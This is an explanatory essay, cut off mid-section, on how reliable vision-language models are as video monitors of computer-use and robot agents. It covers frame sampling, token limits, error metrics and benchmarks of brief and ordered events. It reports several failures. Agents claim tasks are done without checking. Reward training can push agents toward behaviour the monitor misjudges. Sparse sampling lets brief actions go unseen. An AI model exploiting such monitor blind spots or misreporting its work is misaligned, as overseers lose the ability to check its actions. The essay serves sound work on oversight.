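# Can an AI monitor watching video of agents be trusted to report what it saw?

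## What does a video monitor do, and what counts as a correct report?

A video monitor is an AI model that receives a recording of another automated system at work and answers questions about what the system did and whether it did what its user asked. The monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text, as the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models do. The recorded system, called the agent, may be a robot or a program that operates a computer through the screen. Papers also call the monitor a judge, verifier, auditor, detector or reward model, mostly depending on its job.

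Developers use monitors because people cannot watch everything. One robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts (*FailBench*; Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). Labeling about a thousand recordings of computer use took roughly 800 hours of human work (*OSReward*; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and training an agent can require millions of such judgments.

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to email a budget file to one colleague, Dana. The agent opens the mail program, attaches the right file, and picks an address that reaches the whole staff, including Dana. It presses send and writes that the task is done. A monitor should report that the agent failed, and a useful monitor can also tell the user why.

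Agents do make mistakes of this sort. OpenAI ran the model behind Operator, its browser-using agent, on 100 typical requests with the safeguards off. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient. Monitors can disagree over such cases. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues recorded people doing long computer tasks, then paired each recording with a slightly different instruction so that competent work became a failure. In one pair, the person posts a message to a company-wide #all-staff channel, which the instruction did not ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording as a success, but GPT-5.5 rejected it. Both models date from April 2026.

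### What the recording contains

A computer-use agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, sets out. The model asks for an action, such as a click, some typing or a fresh screenshot. A program carries out the action on the machine and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model asks for nothing more. The record of one attempt, its trajectory, is therefore usually a series of stills with actions in between. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

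τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where s₀ is the opening screenshot, a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the screenshot after it, and T is the number of steps. The trajectories that Sun and colleagues collected also hold the agent's written reasoning at every step. Trajectories can be long: the median one in *AgentHorizon* has 121 steps, and the longest has 358.

The record may also include the agent's closing message, but that message is weak evidence. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking the result.

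In robotics, the agent is a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further to output motor commands. The recording comes from a fixed camera beside the robot, a camera on its wrist, or both. *FailBench* draws on 14 public collections of such footage, two of which supply only a start frame and an end frame. It gives its monitors only the images and the instruction, although four of the collections also recorded contact forces or sound.

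A monitor needs the instruction the agent was given as well as the footage. If it sees an email go to the whole staff, it can't tell whether that was a mistake without knowing who was supposed to receive it. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, a 2026 model with downloadable weights, it accepted 98.9% of the recordings, whether or not they matched the request.

### What people use the answer for

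The lowest-stakes use of a monitor is scoring an evaluation, where a missed failure raises the agent's score and a false alarm lowers it. A developer can still compare two agents if these errors affect both equally. But the comparison is misleading if the monitor relies on the agents' closing messages and one agent simply writes more confident ones.

Developers also use monitors to filter training data, keeping the attempts that the monitor accepts as examples for the next model to imitate. A false alarm discards a good example, while a missed failure trains the next model on a mistake such as the all-staff email.

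A monitor's mistakes matter more when its answer is used as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), for instance, a model receives the task and the last five screenshots, and its success label is the reward for a computer-use agent. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the monitor accepts, so the agent can learn behaviour that the monitor consistently misjudges as correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in the reward while training two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but eventually reached about the same level as without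 the errors. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, learning stalled below that level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", true performance fell to nearly zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen.

That experiment used text, not video. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) supports the same conclusion for vision-language rewards. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned less well when simulated reward models rewarded them for unfinished instructions than when they got no instruction reward at all. I therefore think missed failures are the more harmful error in training, though neither work measured this on recordings of real computer use.

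A monitor can also act on a single attempt by having the agent try again. Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, had vision-language models judge screenshots of tasks on macOS. The judges were right at most 73% of the time, but their feedback still raised the agents' success rate by a relative 27%. So a mediocre monitor can be useful if retries are harmless. If the agent had sent the file to Dana alone and the monitor raised a false alarm, the retry would send it to her again.

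A monitor meant to stop an agent has to report problems early. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on robot policies, calls for an alert soon enough that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help, and measures accuracy against detection time. Its detector uses the policy's internal signals instead of footage, but a video monitor meant to stop agents faces the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. An alarm raised after the email has been sent is too late to stop it, while a false alarm halts an agent that was doing fine.

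Finally, a monitor can alert a person. OpenAI's agent Operator had a monitor that checked the current screenshot for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or email to hijack the agent. The monitor paused the agent if anything looked suspicious. In OpenAI's January 2025 test, it caught 76 of 77 attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Each false alarm takes up somebody's attention, and the rarer real failures are, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

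### Verdict, account and time

These jobs call for different outputs. A verdict is a yes or no on whether the agent did what it was told, and it doesn't need to describe what happened. For example, *RoboJev* (2026), a monitor for robots, receives ten frames and the instruction and returns only a probability of success.

An account is a description made of separate claims, each of which can be true or false. For the email, the claims might be that the agent opened the mail program, attached the budget file, addressed the message to the staff list, pressed send, and declared the task done. A monitor can reach the right verdict with a false account, for example by rejecting a failed attempt but wrongly claiming that the agent attached the wrong file. It can also make only true claims but leave out the recipient, the one fact the user needed.

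Lù and colleagues asked their judges to name the type of failure as well as detect it. GPT-5.5, using tools that let it choose which screenshots to open, rejected 90.0% of the failures in the harder part of the benchmark. But across the whole benchmark, it both rejected and correctly labelled only 24.1% of the attempts that reached the goal but did something harmful and unrequested on the way. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement over categories, but a high score for verdicts still gives little assurance that the reasons behind them are correct.

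The third output is the step or second at which something went wrong. In the email case, there are at least two candidates, when the agent chose the address and when it pressed send. A monitor that identifies the choice of address leaves room to intervene before the email is sent. Rosset and colleagues built a system that returns a verdict, a score for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, and a diagnosis that identifies the step where each failure occurred. Most published tests grade only the verdict.

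### Who decides what the right answer was

To test a monitor, researchers compare its answer with a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. People often assign this label. Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently review every screenshot, action and written thought in each trajectory. They kept the label when all three annotators agreed, and two senior reviewers decided the remaining cases together.

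People still need a rule for what counts as success, and researchers use different ones. Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives a correct answer it neither obtained nor verified on the machine. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They judge that such a user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an unrequested warranty in the shopping basket. The all-staff email fails by that standard, even though Dana got her file.

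Other benchmarks set the gold label with a script that inspects the resulting state. A script that checks only whether Dana received the file would pass the all-staff email, and a monitor that correctly reported the email as a mistake would be marked wrong. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found similar gaps in two benchmarks for software agents by adding unrequested changes to correct runs. AppWorld's tests accepted a run that sent the same payment request twice. WorkArena's check of online forms, when it ran once after submission, accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich wrote these changes by hand after reading the code, so the counts do not show how often agents make such changes without being caught.

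A check of the final state also doesn't show how the agent got there, a limit that *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes in the scoring of the OSWorld benchmark. If the agent had emailed the staff, recalled the message and then written to Dana alone, the final state might look correct. A correct report would have to include the email to the staff and its recall.

### Counting the errors

With gold labels in hand, three measures describe a monitor's verdicts:

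- Fail recall is the share of failed attempts that the monitor recognises as failures.
- Success recall is the share of successful attempts that it accepts as successes.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of fail recall and success recall.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks like the email, and 80 succeed and 20 fail. Monitor A answers "success" every time. Monitor B examines the recordings and makes some mistakes.

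| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Failures rejected (of 20) | 0 | 14 |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Success recall | 100% | 80% |
| Fail recall | 0% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Monitor A is useless, but it has the best plain accuracy because it always gives the same answer and most attempts happen to have that outcome. Balanced accuracy gives any monitor with a constant answer a score of 50%, however unevenly the outcomes are split.

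This problem has occurred in published work. RoboFAC-7B, a 2025 model trained to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad and can give nearly the same score to monitors with different strengths. On the harder part of *AgentHorizon*, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools scores 77.7%, and Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole record at once, scores 77.6%. Gemini rejected 89.7% of the failures but accepted only 65.6% of the successes, while Qwen rejected 61.5% of the failures and accepted 93.8% of the successes. Someone who wants to keep bad examples out of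 training data should prefer Gemini here, and someone who wants to avoid needless retries should prefer Qwen.

### Two meanings of trust

Trusting a monitor can mean expecting it to be right most of the time. It can also mean expecting its answer to depend on the footage, so that a different recording would have produced a different answer. A monitor can meet either expectation without meeting the other.

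A third monitor ignores the images and copies the agent's closing message. If, in the same 100 attempts, the agent admits failure in 12 of the 20 that failed and declares success in the other 88, this monitor has a success recall of 100% and a fail recall of 60%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 80%, higher than that of monitor B, which examined the recordings. Yet it will miss the all-staff email every time, because the agent declared that task done. Real monitors do rely on the agent's words, and Sun and colleagues connect this with leniency bias, a tendency to accept failures more often than to reject successes.

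An accuracy score alone can't show whether a monitor relies on the footage. Testing that requires changing or removing the footage and checking whether the answers change. When Lù and colleagues removed the screenshots and left only the instruction and the list of actions, balanced accuracy fell to 57.7%, not far above chance, so the text alone was not enough, at least on those recordings.

A monitor that relies on the footage can still be wrong. It might look at the recipient field, mistake the name of the staff list for Dana's, and accept the attempt. A sharper image or a better model could fix that error, but sharper images wouldn't help a monitor that copies the closing message.

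## How much of the footage reaches the model?

A monitor can only mistake the staff list for Dana's name if it received a frame that shows the recipient field, and it may not have received one. Before the model starts to answer, software selects frames from the recording, shrinks them and converts them into a limited number of units, and each step discards information.

### From recording to tokens

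A ten-minute recording at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. Gemini takes one frame per second unless the developer changes the rate, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, which warns that fast action may lose detail at the default rate. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for a 2026 model, lists text and images as inputs but not video. A developer therefore has to pick frames from the recording and send them to that model as images, with at most 1,500 per request.

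For models with downloadable weights, the operator's software samples the frames, often with a cap on their number. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave most such models one frame per second, up to 64 frames, which were the testers' settings rather than the makers' defaults. When a video yielded more than 64 frames, the testers thinned them evenly, so a ten-minute recording would have supplied one frame every 9.4 seconds. A developer therefore needs to know the cap as well as the nominal rate to judge how much of a long recording the model receives. Sometimes neither number is available. ByteDance's Seed-2.0 models, from February 2026, accept video directly, but the logs did not show how many frames the models received or how ByteDance's software had chosen them.

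The next loss is in resolution. A model cuts each image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into tokens, the units in which it processes all input. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1024 × 1024-pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches and counts 1.2 tokens per patch, or 1,229 in total. At that rate, a full-HD screenshot (1920 × 1080 pixels) takes about 2,450 tokens.

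Gemini has a maximum number of tokens per image instead. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per video frame by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at the high setting. (Google's video guide gives slightly lower numbers, 66 and 258.) A still image gets 1,120 by default, and up to 2,240 at a setting that Google recommends for uses such as operating a computer. By default, then, a screenshot sent as a picture gets 16 times as many tokens as the same screenshot in a video. If 70 tokens divided a full-HD screen evenly, each would cover a square about 170 pixels wide, which can hold several lines of an email. Google recommends the high setting for dense text. A monitor left on the default might receive the frame with the recipient field but be unable to read the address.

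All the tokens have to fit into the context window, the amount of input a model can process at once. Gemini's static mode uses about 100 tokens per second of video by default and 300 at high resolution, including sound. A million-token window therefore holds about three hours of video at the default setting, or one hour at high resolution. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. If its images use as many tokens as in OpenAI's example, it can take about 376 full-HD screenshots, far fewer than the 1,500 images OpenAI allows. Developers can save space by pruning tokens that seem redundant, or by cropping a robot's video to the part that matters, but then the monitor can't see what happened in the parts they discard.

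### The chance of catching a brief event

Suppose an event stays visible for d seconds and the sampled frames are s seconds apart. Let u be the time from the start of the event to the next sampled frame. If the event's timing has nothing to do with the sampling, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and s. A frame shows the event only if u is less than d, so

P(at least one frame) = min(1, d/s)

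When the software reduces a ten-minute recording to 32 frames, the frames are 600/32 = 18.75 seconds apart. A dialog that stays open for 2 seconds has a 2/18.75, or about 11%, chance of appearing in at least one of them. At one frame per second, an event that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame.

One frame may not be enough. Say the dialog warns that the email will go to 412 people and offers two buttons, Send and Cancel. A single frame can show the warning, but showing something change while the dialog is open, such as the pointer moving to a button, takes two. The second frame arrives at u + s, and it has to arrive before the event ends. So u must be less than d − s, which gives

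P(at least two frames) = min(1, max(0, d/s − 1))

This probability is zero unless d is greater than s, and it is 1 only when d is at least 2s. At one frame per second, no sample can show a change within a 0.4-second event.

The table applies both formulas to a ten-minute recording.

| Input | Frames | Spacing | 2 s dialog, one frame | 2 s dialog, two frames | 0.4 s event, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
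| 32 frames | 32 | 18.75 s | 11% | 0% | 2% |
| One per second, capped at 64 | 64 | 9.4 s | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| 376 full-HD screenshots | 376 | 1.6 s | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| One per second, no cap | 600 | 1 s | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Five per second, no cap | 3,000 | 0.2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For Gemini, the frames in the last row use about 210,000 tokens at default resolution, well within a million-token window. At this length, the default sampling rate limits how much of the footage reaches the model more than the window size does. An hour of video at five frames per second would not fit in the window.

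These chances matter most for events that leave no trace. A later frame may show a sent email in the Sent folder, but a dismissed warning is gone. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't time its actions around the sampling. Starting the sampling at a random moment removes the need for that assumption, because u is then random whatever the agent does.

Many recordings of computer use consist of one screenshot per action, so the sampling happens before the monitor receives anything. If a dialog opens and closes between two screenshots, it is missing from the recording, and no monitor setting can recover it.

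### How models do on momentary events

*Moment-Video* tests models on 1,000 videos, each with one question that depends on a brief event. The set includes 218 recordings of software interfaces, and the rest show nature, industry, games, people, animals and AI-generated scenes. Annotators timed the decisive events in 300 of the videos. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted no more than one second.

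The annotators picked the event first and wrote the question afterwards. Two of them then checked that nobody could work out the answer from the surrounding footage. In one game clip, for instance, the ammunition counter fell from 30 to 27 and so gave away how many times the character had thrown a weapon, so they masked the counter. The questions come in four types:

- Occurrence (135 questions): did a brief event happen, or what changed?
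- Counting (472): how many times did something happen?
- Action description (308): how did the event unfold, for example in which direction or with which target?
- Temporal reasoning (85): what followed from the event, given the states before and after it?

To be marked correct on a multiple-choice question, a model had to pick the right option under every tested ordering. A language model graded the open answers and agreed with human graders about 97% of the time.

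The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for four models released in 2026. Seed-2.0-Pro used ByteDance's own video processing, and the other models got one frame per second. The human figures come from 300 responses to 200 of the questions.

| | Overall | Occurrence | Counting | Description | Reasoning | Software interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
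| Seed-2.0-Pro | 39.6 | 50.4 | 31.1 | 47.1 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 32.6 | 19.7 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 27.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 15.9 | 36.7 | 30.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 23.9 |

Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest of the 34 models. The newest, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash from September 2026, scored 22.6%. Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude model, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the best current models may do better.

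One of the questions is close to what a monitor of a computer-use agent has to answer. A recording shows somebody browsing a website, and the model has to name the button that opened the next page. Seed-2.0-Pro correctly answered "NeurIPS". Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Kimi 2.6, Qwen3.5-27B and MiMo-v2.5 each named a different wrong button, and none of their answers was hedged.

Some of these errors come from sampling. When Liu and colleagues raised the rate from one frame per second to five, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% to 38.3%, but it fell to 36.6% at sixteen. On 299 videos short enough to stay under its 50-frame cap, GPT-5.4 rose from 17.1% to 31.8% at eight frames per second. Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026, gained little, rising from 24.1% to 25.7% at sixteen. The input settings can also change how models rank. With one frame per second and a cap of 64 frames, Seed-2.0-Pro dropped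 from 39.6% to 24.0%, below the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite, which scored 33.1%.

To find out how much the missing frames explain, two annotators looked at the frames the models had received for the 300 timed videos. At one frame per second, the frames adequately showed only 42% to 44% of the decisive events. The capture formula gives a higher figure, up to 70% for events averaging 0.7 seconds, because it counts any frame that falls within the event, even if that frame is unclear or misses the part that matters. The 64-frame cap also spaces frames further apart in longer videos.

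At eight frames per second, coverage rose to between 90% and 97%. For the four open models in this comparison, the annotators judged the frames sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but the models answered 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 36% correctly where its frames were sufficient. Brief events therefore require better sampling, but on this evidence most of the errors would remain even with perfect sampling.

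A correct report of a brief action doesn't prove that the monitor received a picture of it. At one frame per second, the models still answered 21% to 24% of the questions correctly when the frames contained none of the necessary evidence. They presumably inferred the answer from the context or guessed.

Liu and colleagues also altered the input to three models. They shuffled the frames of all 1,000 videos, and in the 300 timed videos they removed the frames that showed the decisive event. The drops are in percentage points.

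| Model | Frames shuffled | Decisive event removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B (2025) | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B (April 2026) | 5.2 | 10.7 |

The answers depended on the footage, apparently more on whether the event was there than on the order of the frames, although the two tests used different sets of questions. Shuffling the frames nearly halved Qwen's score on counting, from 21.4% to 11.0%, but left its score on occurrence about the same. This is consistent with what each task requires, since a single frame can show that something happened, but telling one repetition from the next takes several frames in order.

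The median video is 8 seconds long, and most are much shorter than a typical recording of an agent. Seed-2.0-Pro scored above 41% on videos under 20 seconds, 34% on those between 20 and 60 seconds, and 5% on those over three minutes. The last group has only 21 videos, so 5% is one correct answer. A monitor has to find brief events in recordings that last many minutes, and this limited evidence suggests that models perform worse at that length.

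### Letting the model choose where to look

Evenly spaced frames cover a loading screen as densely as the moment when the agent presses Send. Liu and colleagues tried two methods that instead choose frames relevant to the question, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Neither consistently raised accuracy with a budget of 64 frames. Even spacing caught 582 of 609 decisive events, while one CLIP method caught 567 and the other about 560.

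On September 1, 2026, Google released a more flexible way for three Gemini models to process video. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads the question, requests a stretch of the video, examines it and decides whether to request more. It can request frames, sound or a transcript, and it can inspect a stretch at a higher frame rate. "Agentic" here refers to the model that watches, not to the agent in the recording. The default is still the static mode, which samples at a fixed rate.

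Google's headline figures are up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% better accuracy. They do not all describe the same test, as PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) points out. These are Google's own results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the static mode at one frame per second and low resolution:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, agentic | Tokens per question, static | Tokens per question, agentic |
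|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 73.7% | 79.0% | 80,900 | 33,600 |
| 1H-VideoQA | 87.5% | 88.5% | 397,600 | 47,700 |
| LVBench | 85.1% | 88.6% | 300,300 | 36,000 |

The 7% is a relative gain, from 73.7% to 79.0% on MINERVA, where the token savings were smallest. On 1H-VideoQA, the model used 88% fewer tokens but gained only one point. Google published no breakdown of the 66% cost reduction. In an example from Google's guide to tokens, a one-hour lecture goes from 1.08 million tokens to 108,000, but the first number matches the high-resolution rate. At the default rate, the static mode would use about 360,000.

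Searching plausibly helps on MINERVA in particular. *MINERVA* (2025), which introduced this benchmark of complex video questions, reports that models failed mainly because they did not locate the right moment. *Active Video Perception* (2026) adds some support from outside Google's product announcement. It describes a system that gathers evidence according to the question and scored 65.6% on MINERVA, against 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

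Doshi and Lučić write that the agentic mode can find split-second changes that sampling one frame per second would miss, but none of the three benchmarks in their charts focuses on such events. Liu and colleagues did not test this mode, although their results give some reason for doubt. When they asked three open models to mark when the decisive events began and ended, the models located all the necessary events in at most 10% of the questions. Those models are weaker than Gemini 3.7 Flash and could not go back for another look, but another look is only useful if the model can identify which part of the video to re-examine.

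The bigger problem for a monitor is that the model searches for what the question asks about. If asked whether the agent emailed the budget file to Dana, it looks for the mail program. Suppose the agent also deleted a folder three minutes earlier, which took two seconds and left no visible trace. The model has no reason to search that part of the recording, and a silent screen recording has no transcript that might mention the deletion. The model can notice it only if it happens to load a frame that shows it. If it skimmed the recording at one frame every ten seconds, the chance of that would be 20%, however closely it then examined the email. Google does not say how often the model samples frames when it skims, and developers can set the frame rate only in static mode.

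Asking "Did the agent do anything it wasn't told to do?" is better, but it still doesn't tell the model what to look for. The three benchmarks don't measure how well a model answers such open questions, because their questions are about particular content in the video. A high score on them is better evidence that a monitor can verify a suspected action than that it can fully report what the agent did.

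Developers also can't easily check afterwards what the model skipped. The response lists each request for more footage, so they can confirm that the search took place. But in Google's sample response, these entries contain identifiers and no start or end times.

Google recommends the static mode when every frame matters. For an agent's recording, it makes sense to run a static pass over the whole video first, with frames spaced according to the shortest event the monitor must not miss, and then use the search to look more closely at whatever that pass turns up. This takes more compute than searching alone, but it guarantees a minimum chance that an action nobody thought to ask about reaches the model.

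## Can the model tell in what order things happened?

Suppose the user also asked the agent to update the travel figures in the budget before sending it. Dana gets the right numbers only if the agent changes the figures and saves the file before attaching it. If it attaches the file first, she gets the old ones. Recordings of the two cases can contain nearly the same screens, so a monitor that recognises every screen but not their order would give both the same verdict and be wrong about one.

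Sometimes the sampled frames aren't enough to determine the order of events. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models notice this, and it distinguishes between an action that is missing from the frames and one whose order is unresolved. If no frame shows the agent changing the figures, a monitor should report that it can't tell which action came first.

### Good scores without order

Many questions about videos don't depend on order. One frame is enough to answer "Which file did the agent attach?" *Video-Index* (2026) tested this on existing benchmarks by showing 32 frames in random order to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy. With only a continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%. A high score on a typical video benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can follow the order of events.

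Researchers use four controls to find out what a model's answers depend on:

| What the model receives | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|
| No video | The wording of the question or the options gives the answer away |
| A single frame, often the last | A still picture is enough |
| All frames, shuffled | The content matters, but its order doesn't |
| All frames, reversed | The model isn't following the order, if the question is about order |

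Reversing the video is the most revealing control for a monitor. If a model follows the order of events, shuffling the frames should reduce its accuracy on two-choice questions about order to chance. Reversing them should push accuracy below chance, because the model will describe the reversed sequence while its answers are still scored against the original.

These controls are easy to get wrong because shuffled frames can still reveal their original order, for example through a clock in the corner of the screen or a half-finished document. The order also remains if each frame keeps its original timestamp. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) varies the frames, their timestamps and the model's internal position codes separately, since each can indicate what came first.

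Some benchmark builders use the controls to select their questions. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) calls a question temporal only if GPT-4o answers it correctly from ordered frames and fails with no frames, with one frame and with shuffled frames. *TOC-Bench* (2026) removes questions that a model can solve without the ordered video. These filters catch only the shortcuts that one model used, so a stronger model may still find others.

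### Pairs of videos that differ only in time

In a stricter test, content alone can't help the model answer. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of videos that last 8.5 seconds on average. Both videos in a pair show the same people, objects and background. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each question flips between the videos.

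A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Every question has two possible answers, so the chance of guessing all four is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6.3%

The rule gives no credit to a model that ignores the video. Such a model gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets exactly one answer in each pair right. Its plain accuracy would still be 50%.

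| | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

Four people split the four trials of each pair, so nobody could compare the two videos side by side. This makes the human score a fair comparison in one important respect.

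Li and colleagues then ran the controls on GPT-5. It got all four answers right for 4.5% of the pairs when given one random frame, 1.5% with text only and 3.0% with shuffled frames. These low scores show that the test has few shortcuts, so GPT-5's 46.3% with ordered frames must come almost entirely from using the order. GPT-5 can use order, but does so unreliably on videos that people find easy, so "time-blind" is too strong a word for it.

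Sampling five frames per second instead of one raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 56.2% and GPT-5's to 51.0%, but both scored lower at ten frames per second than at five. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0% on a subset of the pairs. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed since.

### Using the last frame instead

A model that can use the order of events may not do so when an easier cue is available. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on clips of people cooking, repairing things or gardening, filmed from the person's own viewpoint. Each clip lasted at most ten seconds and stopped just before the result of a step became visible. The model had to say what the person was trying to do, why, and what would come next. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with human-written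 ones.

On 640 of these steps, Pan and colleagues compared the ordered clip with the same frames shuffled and with the last frame alone. The table shows how many points the ordered clip gained or lost relative to each. An asterisk marks differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Ordered clip vs. shuffled | Ordered clip vs. last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | −0.3 | −1.4 |
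| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.6 | −7.4* |
| Molmo2-8B | +2.4* | −2.7* |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | +1.4 | −3.1* |

Three of the four models scored higher when they saw only the last frame than when they saw the full clip. All four scored 34 to 41 points lower when they got only the name of the scene, so they were not just guessing from the setting. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage also lowered the scores of three models, by 3.6 to 6.4 points, but the number of frames stayed at 16, so the earlier footage left fewer frames for the current step.

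The task favours the last frame because what a person does next depends mostly on the current situation, and a ten-second clip contains little sequence to follow. The result shows that extra footage can distract these models from a picture that already holds most of the answer, but not that they can't follow a sequence. A monitor that relied mainly on the last frame would resemble a script that checks only the final state, and would tend to miss an email that the agent sent to the whole staff and then recalled.

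Training a model to give right answers doesn't necessarily teach it to use the order of frames. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models from 2025, with rewards a program could check. They compared ordered with shuffled frames in 41 combinations of model, training data and test. In 38 of them, the true order had no clear advantage (the 95% interval included zero).

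That doesn't rule out an advantage. Some of the questions may not need order at all, and the intervals were typically about ten points wide. Many are too wide to exclude drops like those Liu and colleagues found when they shuffled frames.

The no-video control is more worrying because the model's score also rose when it saw no frames. After training on simulated collisions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with ordered frames, a gain that could be due to chance, and from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames. The model had apparently learned something about the answer format or the likely answers. After the training, it also scored 26.7 points lower on questions about real videos. If a developer trains a monitor on its verdicts, its score could improve for similar reasons, and the developer would discover this only by running the controls before and after training.

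The one clear exception was the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained a 12.4-point advantage from ordered frames after the same training. Sadhu and Cooper suggest, but did not test, giving reward only when the answer depends on the order.

### Judging a claim about order

A monitor usually has to decide whether a statement such as "the agent saved the file, then attached it" is true, which is slightly different from answering a question. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tests whether a video judge can separate true claims from false ones, and whether it matters what makes a claim false.

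Each video has a true claim of the form "First A. Then B. Finally C." One kind of false claim rearranges the same events, which tests whether the model can tell what order they happened in. Another kind replaces one event with something from a different video, which tests whether the model can tell which events happened at all.

The first test used Qwen3-VL-8B and 211 everyday videos, with claims about two events. When asked which event came first, the model was right 64% of the time. When shown two claims with opposite orders, it picked the right one 62% of the time. When it judged each claim separately, it gave the true one a higher score in only 52% of the videos. On content rather than order, it was right more than 90% of the time in all three formats.

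The model sometimes had information about the order of events but did not use it when scoring claims. It named the first event correctly in 135 videos, but scored the claims correctly in only 81 of them. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations also separated true claims from reordered ones better than the model's own scores did, although still not well.

#### Why the scores hide the order

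Choi and colleagues measured a judgment by the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" as its first word:

s = z(Yes) − z(No)

where z is the raw score the model assigns to each word. For a true claim with score s⁺ and a reordered claim with score s⁻ about the same video, they split the scores into two parts:

b = (s⁺ + s⁻)/2 and δ = s⁺ − s⁻

The midpoint b measures how readily the model accepts any claim about these events, and the gap δ measures how much more readily it accepts the true order than the wrong one.

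In one invented recording, the true claim scores 3.0 and the reordered one 2.6. In another, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The model scores the right order higher both times, by 0.4 and 0.3. But all four scores are above the cutoff of zero, so it answers "Yes" to all four claims. Moving the cutoff doesn't fix this, because any cutoff high enough to reject the false claim at 2.6 also rejects the true claim at 0.4.

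The real data showed a similar pattern, with the midpoint varying about twice as much from video to video as the gap did. A monitor that judges one claim about one recording has only the combined score, which mostly reflects whether the events look familiar from the footage.

#### Training on reordered claims

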